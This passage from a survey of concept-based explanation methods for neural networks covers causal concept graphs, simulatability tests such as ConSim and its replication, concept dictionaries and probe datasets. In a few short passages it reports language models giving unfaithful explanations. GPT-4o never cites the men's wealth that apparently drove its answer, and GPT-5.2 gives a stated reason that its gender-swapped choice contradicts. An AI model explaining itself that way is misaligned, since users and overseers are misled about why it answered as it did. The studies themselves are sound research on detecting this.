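### Graphs from chains of counterfactuals

All the methods so far need someone to supply the concepts, but in the method that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues published in June 2026, the model being explained generates them. Ordinary texts contain too few combinations of concepts for a reliable causal graph, so the method creates more combinations. The model starts with a real text and rewrites it to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one possible answer. For instance, it might remove the words about light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", which makes migraine less likely. The program keeps the new text if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did, then uses it as the start of the next rewrite. After 11 rounds, an algorithm searches all the texts for causal links.

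The researchers had no true graph to compare against, so they tested whether the concepts that point directly to the answer predict it well. On LIBERTy's disease data, those concepts predicted 67% of Gemini 2 Flash's answers, against 61% for an average set of other concepts. Beating the average is easy, because many of the other sets are small or leave out something important. With three diseases, 67% also corresponds to a completeness of only (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.5. The paper doesn't report a causal test, which would check whether the graph predicts what happens to the answer in LIBERTy's counterfactual pairs.

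### Do stated reasons match measured effects?

A language model can also explain its answers in words, and these explanations usually mention concepts. To check them, Matton and colleagues measure how much the model's answers change when GPT-4o edits a concept in the question, and how often the model's explanations cite that concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements across concepts, so it is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers.

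One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
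| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation is −0.5. The published score is −0.34, because the statistical model also uses data from the other questions. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and said the behaviour was ambiguous. When the question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered its caution, but GPT-4o never gave this as a reason in its explanations.

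On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest both times, but the uncertainty is large. On the bias questions, its 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00, while GPT-4o's runs from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are more than two years old.

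Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) used a cruder test on six language models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the model had answered correctly and 39.8% when it had answered wrongly. The researchers took this as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts.

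That conclusion is too strong. If three findings all indicate the same disease, deleting any one of them leaves enough evidence for the diagnosis, even if the model uses all three. Correct answers to easy questions are the most likely to have such spare evidence, while a model that is guessing may change its answer after any edit. In the same paper, paraphrasing the questions with GPT-4o-mini changed about 22% of the answers, averaged over the six models, which is almost as many as the deletions changed. By the standard of Yang and colleagues, the experiment therefore gives little evidence that even the 23.3% were real reasons. The large effects that Matton and colleagues found, such as the influence of gender on GPT-3.5's choice of nurse, are much harder to attribute to wording.

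Asking a model to edit a text so that its own prediction changes avoids some of these problems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested this on ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which were told to change the text as little as possible. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to name the reasons for their prediction and then edit those parts, the edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but flipped the prediction less often.

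## Do concept explanations help anyone predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict its answers. Simulatability tests therefore show an explanation to a person or another model, called the simulator, who then guesses the explained model's outputs on new inputs. The score is the share of correct guesses. The explanation's contribution is this score minus the score of a simulator who saw no explanation.

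The result depends heavily on which inputs the test uses. Suppose a classifier reads short biographies, names each person's profession and is right 90% of the time. A simulator who knows nothing about the classifier but always recognises the profession will predict 90% of its outputs correctly. The classifier's mistakes are a better test of whether an explanation helps. If it labels a jaw surgeon "dentist", a simulator is more likely to predict this after learning that the classifier relies on words about the mouth.

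### Picture or caption?

An early study by Kim and colleagues ran a related but narrower test with 50 people. It used the networks they had trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each participant judged one network in six tasks. In each task, they looked at four photographs with saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 10 how much the network had relied on the picture and on the caption. The maps correctly showed participants which had mattered more 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

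In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, write that people who saw TCAV scores instead were "almost always" right. They give no figure, and the original paper describes no such group. It only compares the participants' ratings with the TCAV scores. The task would also have been very easy with TCAV, because someone who sees 0.9 for the picture and 0.2 for the caption only has to pick the larger number. Participants did not have to predict a network's output for a new photograph.

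### Language models in place of people

Comparing many explanation methods properly would take a large number of participants. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, therefore used language models as simulators. Their test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
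3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they could give the answer away.

The classifier's tasks were to recognise professions from biographies, opinions from film reviews and emotions from tweets. It was wrong on half of the 40 texts. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7. Some methods found 500 concepts, far too many for a prompt or a person, so the simulator received only the most important ones. Describing a concept by the words that activated it most strongly usually worked better than using a label written by a language model.

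Scores on different tasks are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how many others each one beat in direct comparisons. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, although it could run only on classifiers they had retrained to have no negative activations. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis, which reconstructed activations best in Fel and colleagues' tests, ranked below giving no explanation.

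The ranking was similar when two Gemini models were the simulators, but there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. In the smaller set of tests that compared simulators, single activations ranked second or third as concepts, even though a single activation seldom means much to a person.

When the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, which suggested that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues therefore ran other tests in which labels such as "Class 0" replaced names such as "surgeon", and in those the explanations clearly helped.

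### High scores without an explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), a replication by the same lead author, casts doubt on both versions of the test. It used six datasets and four newer simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking was broadly the same, but with sparse autoencoders now first. The replication also tested explanations that score individual words and explanations written in ordinary sentences.

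On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and the class names. This is surprisingly high, because the classifier got half the test texts wrong. If it is wrong on 10 of 20 texts, a simulator that always gives the correct label matches it on only 10, for a score of 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 matches it on 14, which must include at least 4 of the 10 errors. The simulators probably managed this because some texts mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way.

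Adding concepts raised the scores of three simulators by only about one to three points on average. For Llama, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, so most answers did not depend on whether the prompt included an explanation.

IMDb film reviews give the clearest evidence that simulators were solving the task themselves. With only the class names, every simulator matched the correct label for more than 90% of the reviews. But they matched the classifier's output for only 45% to 53%, whatever the prompt contained, which is about what a simulator would score by labelling every review correctly. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed didn't raise the scores, and generally lowered them.

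The quality of the concepts also made little difference. One test used biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", a sparse autoencoder produced a concept with the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of the class. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, produced a concept with "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against it. The first concept looks far more helpful, but both methods had an average score of 0.712. If a biography mentions filling teeth, a simulator can answer "dentist" without either list.

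Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most clearly when simulators had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where class names alone were less help.

### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from answering "dentist" directly, but it creates another problem, because the simulator must then infer what "Class 0" means and an explanation can reveal that.

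To measure this, Poché and colleagues built a deliberately empty explanation, called classes-as-concepts, in which the only concept for each class is its name. When the class names are visible, it explains the output "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which adds nothing. When they are hidden, it explains "Class 0" with "surgeon", so the simulator can again sort the biographies itself. The table shows how much the empty explanation and the best real method each improved Qwen's score over no explanation.

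| Explanation | Class names visible | Class names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Classes-as-concepts | no significant change | +0.138 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +0.02 at most | +0.116 |

The empty explanation beat every real concept method once the class names were hidden, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. Removing class names from the explanations would not stop them from revealing the classes, because "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify a dentist just as well. The sparse autoencoder's gain of 0.116 may therefore come largely from revealing the classes. This also weakens ConSim's ranking. The methods differ mainly when the names are hidden, so the ranking may reflect how clearly each method's words identify a class.

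Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty baseline of this kind, testing more of the classifier's errors, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge. They also advise using several simulators, reporting results for each, and repeating the test often enough to get stable estimates.

Testing on more of the model's errors looks especially useful. If the model had misclassified every test text, a simulator that labelled them all correctly would score 0, so solving the task would no longer help. The empty baseline is easy to run and shows how much of a score could come from revealing the classes.

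The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might imitate a classifier better, but it would also be better at the task itself, so it is hard to predict whether explanations would help it more.

### When a model explains its own answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains with a different kind of explanation. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers in words. In one task, the model reads a patient's details and predicts whether the patient has heart disease.

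Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It then predicts what the first model will answer in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases come from real records and usually differ in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

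If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Several differences in design could account for the contrast with the replication:

| | Replication of ConSim | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* |
|---|---|---|
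| Explanation | Concepts from a classifier's activations | The model's own account of one answer |
| New case | A different text | A real case that closely resembles the first |
| Can the observer solve the task alone? | Often | Less easily, since the details seldom settle the answer |
| Observers | Four models with up to 15 billion parameters | Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash |

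How closely the new case resembles the explained one probably matters most. If an explanation cites the patient's age and only the age changes, whoever is predicting the model's output can focus on that change. A list of concepts for a whole class gives much less guidance about one particular text. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and the second doesn't show that concepts from a network's activations would help in its setting.

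Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanations contain self-knowledge. They replaced each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Explanations from a model with no access to the first model's reasoning therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The rest is evidence of self-knowledge, but it seems that any sensible argument for the answer would provide most of the gain.

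Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Can people recognise the concepts?

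People have to understand a concept before they can use it to predict anything. Researchers often test this understanding separately, and some have tried to automate the test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, collected the words that activated a concept most strongly and measured how similar they were in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two words is the cosine similarity of their lists. The concept's readability score is the average over all pairs. A concept whose top words include "north", "west" and "southern" scores high, and one with "carbohydrates", "musician" and "caution" scores low.

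Three people rated the same concepts from 1 to 5. The best version of the automatic score agreed with them more closely than a much more expensive method that used GPT-4 did. Most of this evidence comes from Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards. The score also misses concepts such as "the last word of a sentence", which is easy to understand even though the words that fit it have unrelated meanings.

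Li and colleagues also measured each concept's faithfulness, meaning how much the model's output changed when they altered that concept in the activations. Readability and faithfulness had correlations of 0.0 to 0.3, so choosing the most readable concepts is a poor way to find the ones that most affect the model's output.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 participants photographs with one visual concept highlighted and asked them to choose the matching concept from five candidates, each shown with example pictures. Each participant judged 15 photographs from five classes, divided equally among the methods ConEx, ACE and MCD, the multi-dimensional method of Vielhaben and colleagues.

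| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that participants could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% |
| ACE | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 34% | 62% |

With about 290 answers per method, ConEx's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 72% score is harder to judge because participants could choose up to three candidates. Random guessing would include the right one 20% of the time with one choice and 60% with three.

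People matched MCD's concepts least accurately, but those concepts did better than ACE's when Elisha and colleagues tested how hiding or revealing concepts changed the network's prediction. This fits the weak correlation that Li and colleagues found. It also fits the 20-person study by Yeh and colleagues, where the clearest concepts were not always the ones needed for the network's predictions.

ConEx also had an advantage in how it finds concepts. It prompts GPT-4o to list visible features of a class, such as a yellow beak, and uses another model to find them in photographs. The concept vector is the average activation of regions that show the feature minus the average activation of regions that show other features. Because these concepts begin as everyday descriptions, they should be easier to recognise than those of ACE and MCD, which start from the network's activations. But the list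 can omit features the network relies on, such as the jerseys that ACE found for basketball. The matching task would not detect such omissions, because participants never had to predict the network's output.

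## Should the concepts come from people or from the model?

Concepts can come from people's vocabulary or from the network's activations, and both sources have drawbacks. A list that people supply is easy to understand, but it can miss features such as the basketball jerseys and tends to confirm what its author expected. Someone who suspects that a classifier uses stripes will test stripes, get a high score and perhaps stop without testing the grass behind the zebras. A list that an algorithm extracts from the activations follows the network more closely, but someone has to work out what each entry means, and several different lists often fit the network equally well.

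### Two dictionaries for one network

A set of concepts is identifiable if the available evidence fits only one version of it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, use Latin and English to illustrate how this can fail. Suppose a network looks at pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and has to say whether the number is "par", Latin for even. Between the picture and the output it has two on-off signals, which its builder has labelled "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one). The builder trains it only on the final answer, with this result:

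| Picture | "nulla" | "unum" | "par" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on | on |
| 1 | on | off | off |

Every output is correct, but the first row, translated with an ordinary Latin dictionary, means "this is a one, so it is even". It would mean "this is a zero, so it is even" if the dictionary translated "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one". Checking more outputs won't reveal the mistake, because a network with the two signals swapped, and its final rule swapped to match, would give the same answer for every picture.

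Labelled examples can determine what each signal stands for. The builder can use them during training, as in a concept bottleneck model, or someone can show the trained network some zeros, see which signal comes on and correct the names. Two signals have only two possible readings, whereas the rotated axes in the stripes-and-grass example allowed infinitely many.

### Different examples, different explanations

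The labelled examples that people use to find or name concepts in a finished network are called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple linear model that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts gave these reasons:

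| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

They also tried NetDissect, which names a single neuron by comparing where it is active in a photograph with where people have outlined a concept. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

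Concept activation vectors did no better. The researchers fitted a vector for each of 32 concepts on each collection, then measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept. The average was below 0.1, so the directions were almost unrelated. Yet most of the vectors worked well on their own collection, ranking a photograph with the concept above one without it about nine times in ten.

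Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of photographs causes the differences. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Some of the difference between vectors may be sampling noise, since vectors vary even between batches from the same source. The researchers advise using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few datasets have concept labels. A user who reads that dogs matter for cornfields therefore needs to know which photographs were used to produce the explanation.

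### Does the network have the concept at all?

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network first detects a toilet and then infers the room. This is less plausible if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of a standard image network, and compared the results with how well networks recognised the classes. They used average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain the concept or class above those that don't, and adjusted it for how rare each concept or class was.

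| Photographs | Concepts, median | Classes, median |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Bathrooms scored 43.3%. The five most important concepts in one method's explanation of them were all harder to recognize: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to recognize than the scene itself.

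They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict. The networks were trained directly on the classes, while each concept was learned only by a linear classifier using features trained for another task. A network can also use toilets in its predictions without detecting every one. Missing a small toilet in the corner of a photograph lowers the concept classifier's score, but the network may rely on the large, obvious ones and on something else in the remaining photographs. A low score is a good reason to run a causal test on the concept before believing the explanation.

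Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks more generally whether networks represent human concepts. In his account, part of a network represents "cat" if it both becomes active for cats and affects what the network does with cats when it is removed or changed. He finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. The features they learn often carry over to new tasks, so they can't all be quirks of one dataset, and TCAV suggests that some match human concepts. But noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that it also relies on patterns people don't use and so couldn't give TCAV examples of.

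He is much more sceptical that single neurons represent concepts. In the original NetDissect work, even the best examples overlapped with the outlined concept by at most 30%, and 4% was enough for a neuron to get a name. In one network, up to 37 neurons counted as "airplane" neurons. Follow-up work found that removing a neuron reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average. He also warns of confirmation bias in a popular technique that generates the picture a neuron responds to most strongly, because people tend to pick out whatever they can name. For one neuron, three runs gave pictures resembling cat heads, car fronts and bees.

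Much of the research since then has looked for directions instead of single neurons, so this part of his criticism matters less now. His two conditions also apply to directions, and the second is still harder to meet. When Wu and colleagues trained slices of a proxy model only to encode a concept, swapping a slice did not reproduce the concept's effect on the output.

### Thirty-two concepts or thirty thousand

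People also have to be able to use the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, each of whom looked at ten photographs. Three of the four groups ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph on a list. A program turned the ticks into a score for each of four scenes, and the researchers checked whether the top-scoring scene was the one the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photographs of each scene and no concepts.

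| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people ticked | Network's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | none to tick | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. Ticking exactly the right concepts would give 100%, because the researchers used only photographs where the correct concepts led to the network's answer. The concepts therefore lost much of their value when people had to find them in a picture, and were barely more useful than a few examples, which took less time.

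The limit of 32 comes from a separate question about how long an explanation people would accept. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing what share of the network's predictions each one accounted for. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Their predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and the prediction task did not include longer lists, so the study can't show how long an explanation can get before people stop understanding it. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

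Even interpreted generously, the limit is far smaller than current concept dictionaries. NetDissect uses 1,197 labelled concepts, and Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 named ones.

Defenders of large dictionaries can reply that nobody has to read them whole, since explaining each output takes only a few entries. Ramaswamy and colleagues' explanation of "bedroom" for the scene classifier partly supports this. It uses 37 concepts, and "bed" has by far the largest weight, 4.2, while the next largest is 1.5. But the eight largest weights, ignoring signs, make up only about half of the total.

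Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, using Steerling-8B. They measured how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response its most active named concepts could account for. It took about 500 concepts to bring the unexplained part below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the concepts account for nothing. This is only 1.5% of the named concepts, but more than 15 times the limit of 32. When they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the output depended on exactly those 16, and the model became worse at predicting text. They left the unnamed concepts out of the measurement, so the full number may be higher.

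Steerling-8B's final design caps named concepts at 32 per word, which would fit the limit, so it isn't clear why the measured number is so much larger. The test may have used concept scores from before the cap applies. Even with the cap, a 200-word reply could draw on a different 32 concepts for each word. The defence therefore works best for someone who wants to understand one short output. It helps an auditor less, because an auditor has to trust the names of thousands of entries without being able to check them.

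### Labels from foundation models

Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, can do much of the human work. As in ConEx, a language model proposes the concepts, and an image-text model marks which of them appear in each photograph. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked three such labelling models against reference labels. In each pair below, the first number is precision, roughly the share of a model's labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of the true labels that it found.

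| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The labels were worst for the shapes, even though shapes are easy to describe. The researchers suspect that these artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training images.

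Poor concept labels don't always lower a model's accuracy, so a developer may not notice them. One concept model trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.96 out of 1 at deciding whether a picture showed a red pill, but only 0.31 at detecting the named concepts. A model with reference labels scored 0.99 on both. On celebrity faces, a model trained on CLIP's labels did slightly better at the task than one with reference labels (0.99 against 0.95) but much worse on the concepts (0.41 against 0.75). Random guessing should score about 0.5 on this concept measure, so some of the figures are oddly low, but the models with reference labels clearly detected the concepts better. The models trained on CLIP's labels can't be getting most of their right answers from the named concepts.

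CLIP and the other two are weak by current standards, and a current model would probably label coloured shapes far better. The tests of vision models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* also used small models, but they suggest an easy fix. Barbiero and colleagues showed two models pairs of pictures of a handwritten digit and asked which was redder. Swapping the two pictures could change the answer. For one of the models, Moondream2, the researchers then ignored its answers and matched each picture's activations to a set of examples sorted by redness. This put every pair in the right order, so the activations contained the information needed to compare the pictures correctly, even when the model's answers were wrong.

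Better labels wouldn't settle which concepts to label, since a language model's list can have the same gaps as a person's. Longer lists don't clearly help. Some of these methods use up to ten thousand proposed concepts for the bird photographs, and Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list raises accuracy by letting more information through, even if its entries mean nothing.

### A library built from text

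Atlas, the pipeline that supplied Steerling-8B's named concepts, starts from a large body of text instead of a list of concepts for one task. Madsen and colleagues built it because they found no existing concept library that was both broad enough and meaningful to people. Lists of common words miss ideas that take several sentences to express, and sparse autoencoders may find directions nobody recognises. They also wanted concepts at several scales, from "machine learning" down to a single training technique, and concepts for tone as well as topic.

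The process has four steps:

1. A program cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model gives each passage about 10 to 15 free-form tags.
2. An algorithm sorts the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together, for instance. About 17,000 clusters are too incoherent to keep.
3. A language model names each remaining cluster, and further rounds merge near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 entries, including a small number from fixed lists for tone and similar categories.
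4. A smaller network learns to assign the entries to new text, and then labels the whole training corpus.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that are unusually common in passages with that concept. They wrote their own name for the list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They judged that it clearly did in 55% of responses, that it was borderline in 27%, and that the list was incoherent in 17%. Other annotators then rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

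This is decent evidence that the names are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the language model names clusters better than people do. The model was given 50 to 100 tags from each cluster before naming it, while the annotators had only the word list. The second phase also covered just 34 concepts, about one in a thousand.

The automatic labels are a weaker point. A language model judged them on new passages and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels taken directly from the tags. The researchers count a label as successful if it scores at least 2, which means the concept is at least minimally present.

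Atlas also reflects the mix of documents it came from, with science accounting for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%. Its concepts describe what the text is about, but a model trained on that text may depend on other things, such as patterns of grammar or the layout of code. Steerling-8B learned to use Atlas during training, but Atlas would be less suitable for explaining a finished model that had never been trained to use it.

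### A dictionary that belongs to no model

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define the concepts in the input itself, before they look at any model. Each dictionary entry d is a pattern of the same size as the input, such as a pen stroke or a waveform. A program writes the input x as a sum of a few entries and a remainder r:

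x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + r

It chooses the amounts α so that ½‖r‖² + λ · Σ|αⱼ| is as small as possible. The first term keeps the remainder small, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. Because r is part of the sum, the model still receives exactly x and gives its usual output. One way to measure the contribution of entry j is then to take it away:

contribution of j = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ)

The entries come from one of three sources:

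- **Learned from data.** An algorithm found 800 strokes from which it could rebuild handwritten digits well. Someone still has to interpret them.
- **Defined by a formula.** A set of about 10,000 small striped patches has a known angle, width and position for every entry. It rebuilt the digits with nearly twice the error, despite being 12 times as large.
- **Measured in a laboratory.** For samples of mixed microbes, the entries were the spectra of 23 microbes grown separately. Their names are certain, but a microbe missing from the library can't appear in an explanation.

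The most convincing test used a network that classified heart recordings by whether the main spike of the heartbeat was narrow or wide, with 95% accuracy. Schnake and colleagues used a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, with at most 150 active in a ten-second recording. The waveforms' contributions suggested that the network detected wide spikes and answered "narrow" when it found none. If so, noise that hides a wide spike should push the answer towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, but extreme noise reversed the trend. This fault matters to doctors because a poor recording could make a patient with a wide spike look healthy.

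Since the dictionary doesn't depend on the model, a user can compare two very different networks in the same terms. But the choice between equally good descriptions of an input doesn't depend on the network either. Suppose the dictionary contains a horizontal stroke (1, 0), a vertical stroke (0, 1) and a diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The input (1, 1) can be written as 1 times the horizontal plus 1 times the vertical, for a total of 2, or as 1.41 times the diagonal, for a total of 1.41. The program picks the diagonal because its total is smaller, even if the network processes the two strokes separately.

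The method also can't handle raw text, because it needs fixed-size inputs and the number of entries it requires grows very quickly with input size. A concept like rude service has no fixed pattern to add to or subtract from a review.

### What makes one set better than another

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* that discovered concepts should capture the main features of the input, support accurate predictions and match ideas that people have. *The Standard Interpretable Model* instead requires that each concept have the same meaning for the user and the model, that the output depend only on the concepts, and that the concepts combine in a way simple enough for a person to follow. The results of Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also stay roughly the same with another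 reasonable probe dataset.

No set does well on all of these, and some of them conflict. A set that captures the input may not describe the model, because a photograph's most prominent features may have no effect on the output. Familiar concepts are easier to use, but Li and colleagues found almost no link between how readable a concept is and how much it affects the output. Schnake and colleagues face a similar choice in their method, between a dictionary written by experts, which can follow their vocabulary, and a learned one, which can reveal something new.

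The sharpest conflict is between keeping the list of concepts short and making it complete. De Santis and colleagues' method sorted photographs into 200 classes with only 30 concepts and was up to 17% more accurate than the next-best method of this kind. It attaches extra numbers to each concept and uses them to set the concept's weight separately for each photograph. Two photographs with the same 30 concept scores can therefore end up in different classes, and a reader can't tell why from the concept names.

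Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. A model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted channel closed most of the gap, but reduced the effect of changing a concept on the output to about a third. Their own design predicted text better than the other concept models and kept about twice as much of that effect as the unrestricted channel did, but with its extra channel switched off, it predicted text roughly as badly as the model that had only concepts. The design makes the concepts easier to control, but the 623 concepts still can't account for most of what a fluent model does.

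The criterion to relax depends on the user. A doctor who must approve one diagnosis is better off with a few familiar findings, as long as the explanation includes a measure of how much of the output they leave unexplained. An engineer looking for an unknown fault needs concepts discovered from the model, and can tolerate a long list and awkward names. Both need evidence that the concepts affect the output.

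A user can also combine the two sources. *ELUDE*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, starts with labelled attributes and adds discovered directions only for what those attributes don't explain. Most of the explanation then uses familiar words, and only a few directions need names. The method worked well for bowling alleys and castles, which already had names.

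## What if the model uses concepts that people have no word for?

The bowling alleys and castles missing from the scene classifier's concept list were easy to name once someone looked at the photographs. But a model could also rely on a pattern that no existing word describes. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. If the move was based on a general idea, nobody has yet put that idea into words.

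*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses this example to argue that explaining a model is partly a communication problem, and that solving it will take new words, or neologisms. Some would name concepts that a machine has and people lack, and others would be used to teach a machine a precise human meaning.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect to find differences even in concepts that the two seem to share. In 2017, for instance, researchers found a single neuron whose activation tracked how positive a text was, and called it a "sentiment neuron". People who see that familiar name may assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new name would remind them to check whether it does.

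A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" covers too much to be informative. Explanations can fail in the same two ways. A full record of a network's calculations is too detailed to help, and saying that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is too general to predict its moves.

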